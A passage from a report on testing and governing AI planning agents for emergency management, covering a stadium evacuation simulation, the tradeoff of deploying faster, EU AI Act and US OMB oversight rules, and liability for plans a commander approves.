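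The first version, in which 100 simulated students passed on rumors after a lockdown announcement, did not persuade the team. They cared about rumors but could not check the results, because many real conversations happen in private channels. They switched to the annual graduation ceremony, a stadium event that anyone can watch.

A version with 500 students also went badly, but its failure was more useful. The team noticed at once that the simulation lacked aisles, bottlenecks, volunteers and people with disabilities, requirements that had been hard to get from interviews. A flawed draft plan may draw out local knowledge in the same way, if reviewers have the time and confidence to point out its flaws.

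By late April 2025 the simulation had 3,000 agents and a realistic stadium but no families, and the team began using recordings of it to train volunteers for that year's ceremony. When the researchers watched the real event in May, more than half of the people there were family and friends, and the worst congestion formed near the family seating as students went to find them.

The team had therefore trusted the simulation enough to train people with it while it left out over half of the crowd. It had looked right to experienced staff, and the details it included were good. The same can happen in shadow mode, where people can come to trust a plan because it contains familiar streets and crews, before anyone has checked it against an event.

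The researchers then added families and raised the number of agents to about 13,000. GPT-4.1 made the agents' decisions, and ordinary rules controlled their movement. The team judged that the new version matched a normal ceremony, including the roughly 20 minutes it takes people to leave. One member said that this "gives us some baseline trust". The check was reasonable but not independent, because the researchers had used the same ceremony to redesign the simulation. Comparing the simulation with the next year's ceremony would be a better test.

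Once it had that trust, the team tested severe-weather and bomb-threat scenarios. In the severe-weather scenario, opening an unused exit in the northwest corner cut the time to evacuate 80 percent of people by 23 percent. Moving the volunteers, one of the main changes the team had been considering, made little difference. The team adopted proposals for new volunteer guidance and separate procedures for different kinds of emergency. The proposal to open the exit went to a feasibility review.

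Li and colleagues call this progression a "trust bootstrap", in which people trust a simulation on ordinary events first and then on unusual ones. The team's confidence grew this way, but it grew faster than the evidence. People calmly leaving a ceremony may behave very differently from people who think there is a bomb. The researchers note that they never observed a real threat and didn't test whether the new procedures make anyone safer.

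An agency can first try a planning agent on incidents its staff know well, such as a road that floods every winter, so that they can find what is missing from its plans. The agency should then keep a separate set of incidents for the real test, and should not treat success on the flooded road as evidence that the agent can plan for a dam failure.

### The case for moving faster

Five stages could take years, and people will die in emergencies during that time. If the agent would have saved some of them, the delay also does harm. Angelidis and colleagues write that a declined request causes a delay of minutes, while a confident wrong map can cause deaths. In a fast flood, a delay of minutes can also cause deaths.

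Suppose an agency expects the agent to prevent four seriously wrong plans a year if it is as good as it seems, and to cause ten more if it isn't. Going live a year earlier is then worthwhile on average if

q × 4 > (1 − q) × 10

where q is the chance that the agent is good. The agency would have to be more than about 71 percent sure. If the agent could prevent ten bad plans and would cause only four, 29 percent would be enough. The numbers are invented, but the formula shows what the argument is about. People who want to move faster usually believe that the current service is poor and that reviewers will catch most of the agent's mistakes. People who want to wait doubt at least one of these.

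The proposal is also biased towards waiting. It measures the agent's agreement with analysts and with their past maps, but does not test whether the agent is better than the analysts. An agent that improved on their work would disagree with them more often and might never be promoted. An agency should add a direct comparison of the two, which the blind panel described above could carry out.

The case for speed is strongest where there is no planner to replace. At 3 a.m., a rural county's only emergency manager may have to choose between an agent's draft and a binder that nobody has opened for two years. Using the agent at L2 there is easy to defend, even with little evidence, as long as the manager can check the most important facts.

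The argument is a much weaker reason to skip tests. Replaying 60 incidents causes no delay if the agency does it while negotiating the contract, and shadow mode can run during staff training. An agency in a hurry can also let the agent handle reversible tasks early, but it shouldn't begin with the stay-at-home message.

### Legal duties and when they start

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the consolidated text as of July 2026, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to override or reverse an output and bring the system to a halt "in a safe state". The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must build in measures for this, specify measures for the agency using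 the system to put in place, or both. Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*, a practitioner's guide, adds that Article 26(2) requires the agency to assign oversight to people with competence, training and authority.

Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each output, except in remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match. A commander who signs every plan but has no training in the system's limits and no practical way to stop it isn't overseeing the system in the legal sense.

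According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), the high-risk list includes systems intended to evaluate and classify emergency calls, dispatch police, firefighters or medical aid, prioritise those dispatches, or triage emergency patients. A planning agent that decides which crews go where first probably belongs on the list, but it is less clear whether one that only maps a flood does.

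The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that, under the draft guidelines, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is classified as high-risk, so an agency can't avoid the category by having a person approve the plan. Some minor roles are exempt, and the Commission gives the example of a tool that polishes staff evaluations after managers have finished them. By analogy, a tool that tidies the wording of a finished plan might be exempt, but an agent that writes the plan would not. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that they aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

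None of these high-risk duties applies to emergency dispatch yet. They were originally due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the dates:

- **2 December 2027:** the duties begin for the listed uses, including emergency dispatch and triage.
- **2 August 2028:** they begin for AI that falls under EU product safety law, such as safety components of certain products.
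- **2 August 2030:** high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply even if they were in service before the duties began.

An older system has to comply sooner if its design changes significantly after the start date. Replacing the model inside a planning agent could well count as such a change, so an agency that upgrades regularly may have to comply before 2030.

The delay is partly due to a lack of technical standards, which would give providers a recognized way to show compliance. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had come out that month and the others were still in development. An agency buying a system now can write the powers in Article 14 into the contract instead of waiting for them to apply.

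In the United States, the main federal rules are in Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on matters such as health, safety or critical infrastructure. The memorandum presumes that AI used for safety-critical functions of emergency services is high-impact. Federal agencies had a year to adopt minimum practices for high-impact AI, including testing before deployment, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, staff training and human oversight. They must stop using a system that doesn't comply unless a senior official grants a waiver.

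The memorandum binds FEMA but not county sheriffs or city fire departments, which make most of the decisions in the first hours of an emergency. State law and grant terms may add duties.

### Who answers for an approved plan

None of these rules settles who is responsible if people die because of a plan a commander approved. An agent can't be punished or sued, so responsibility has to fall on people and organizations, and more than one may share it.

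The flood plan covered only Zone A because it relied on a river reading from 13:00. If the record beside the task showed the time and the commander signed without looking, much of the fault is the commander's. If the software had dropped the time and presented the reading as current, the provider bears much of the responsibility. If the agency gave one tired person two minutes to approve a 40-page plan, most of the responsibility belongs to the managers who set up the process. The same is true if exercises had shown that reviewers miss half of the errors and the agency still relied on a single signature.

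The law follows this division only roughly. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so people injured by a defective system can claim from its manufacturer without proving negligence. The directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Claims against the emergency service itself depend on national law. In the United States, governments are often immune from lawsuits over discretionary decisions in a disaster, though the rules vary by state. An injured resident may therefore be unable to win a claim even when an inquiry finds that the approval process was bad.

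Before the first live incident, an agency can at least decide who sets the agent's level of authority, who may approve its plans and who can withdraw the agent from use. It should also record the version of the agent, the data it used, the changes reviewers made and how long they had to review each plan. Without those records, investigators will see only who signed the plan and will probably blame that person.
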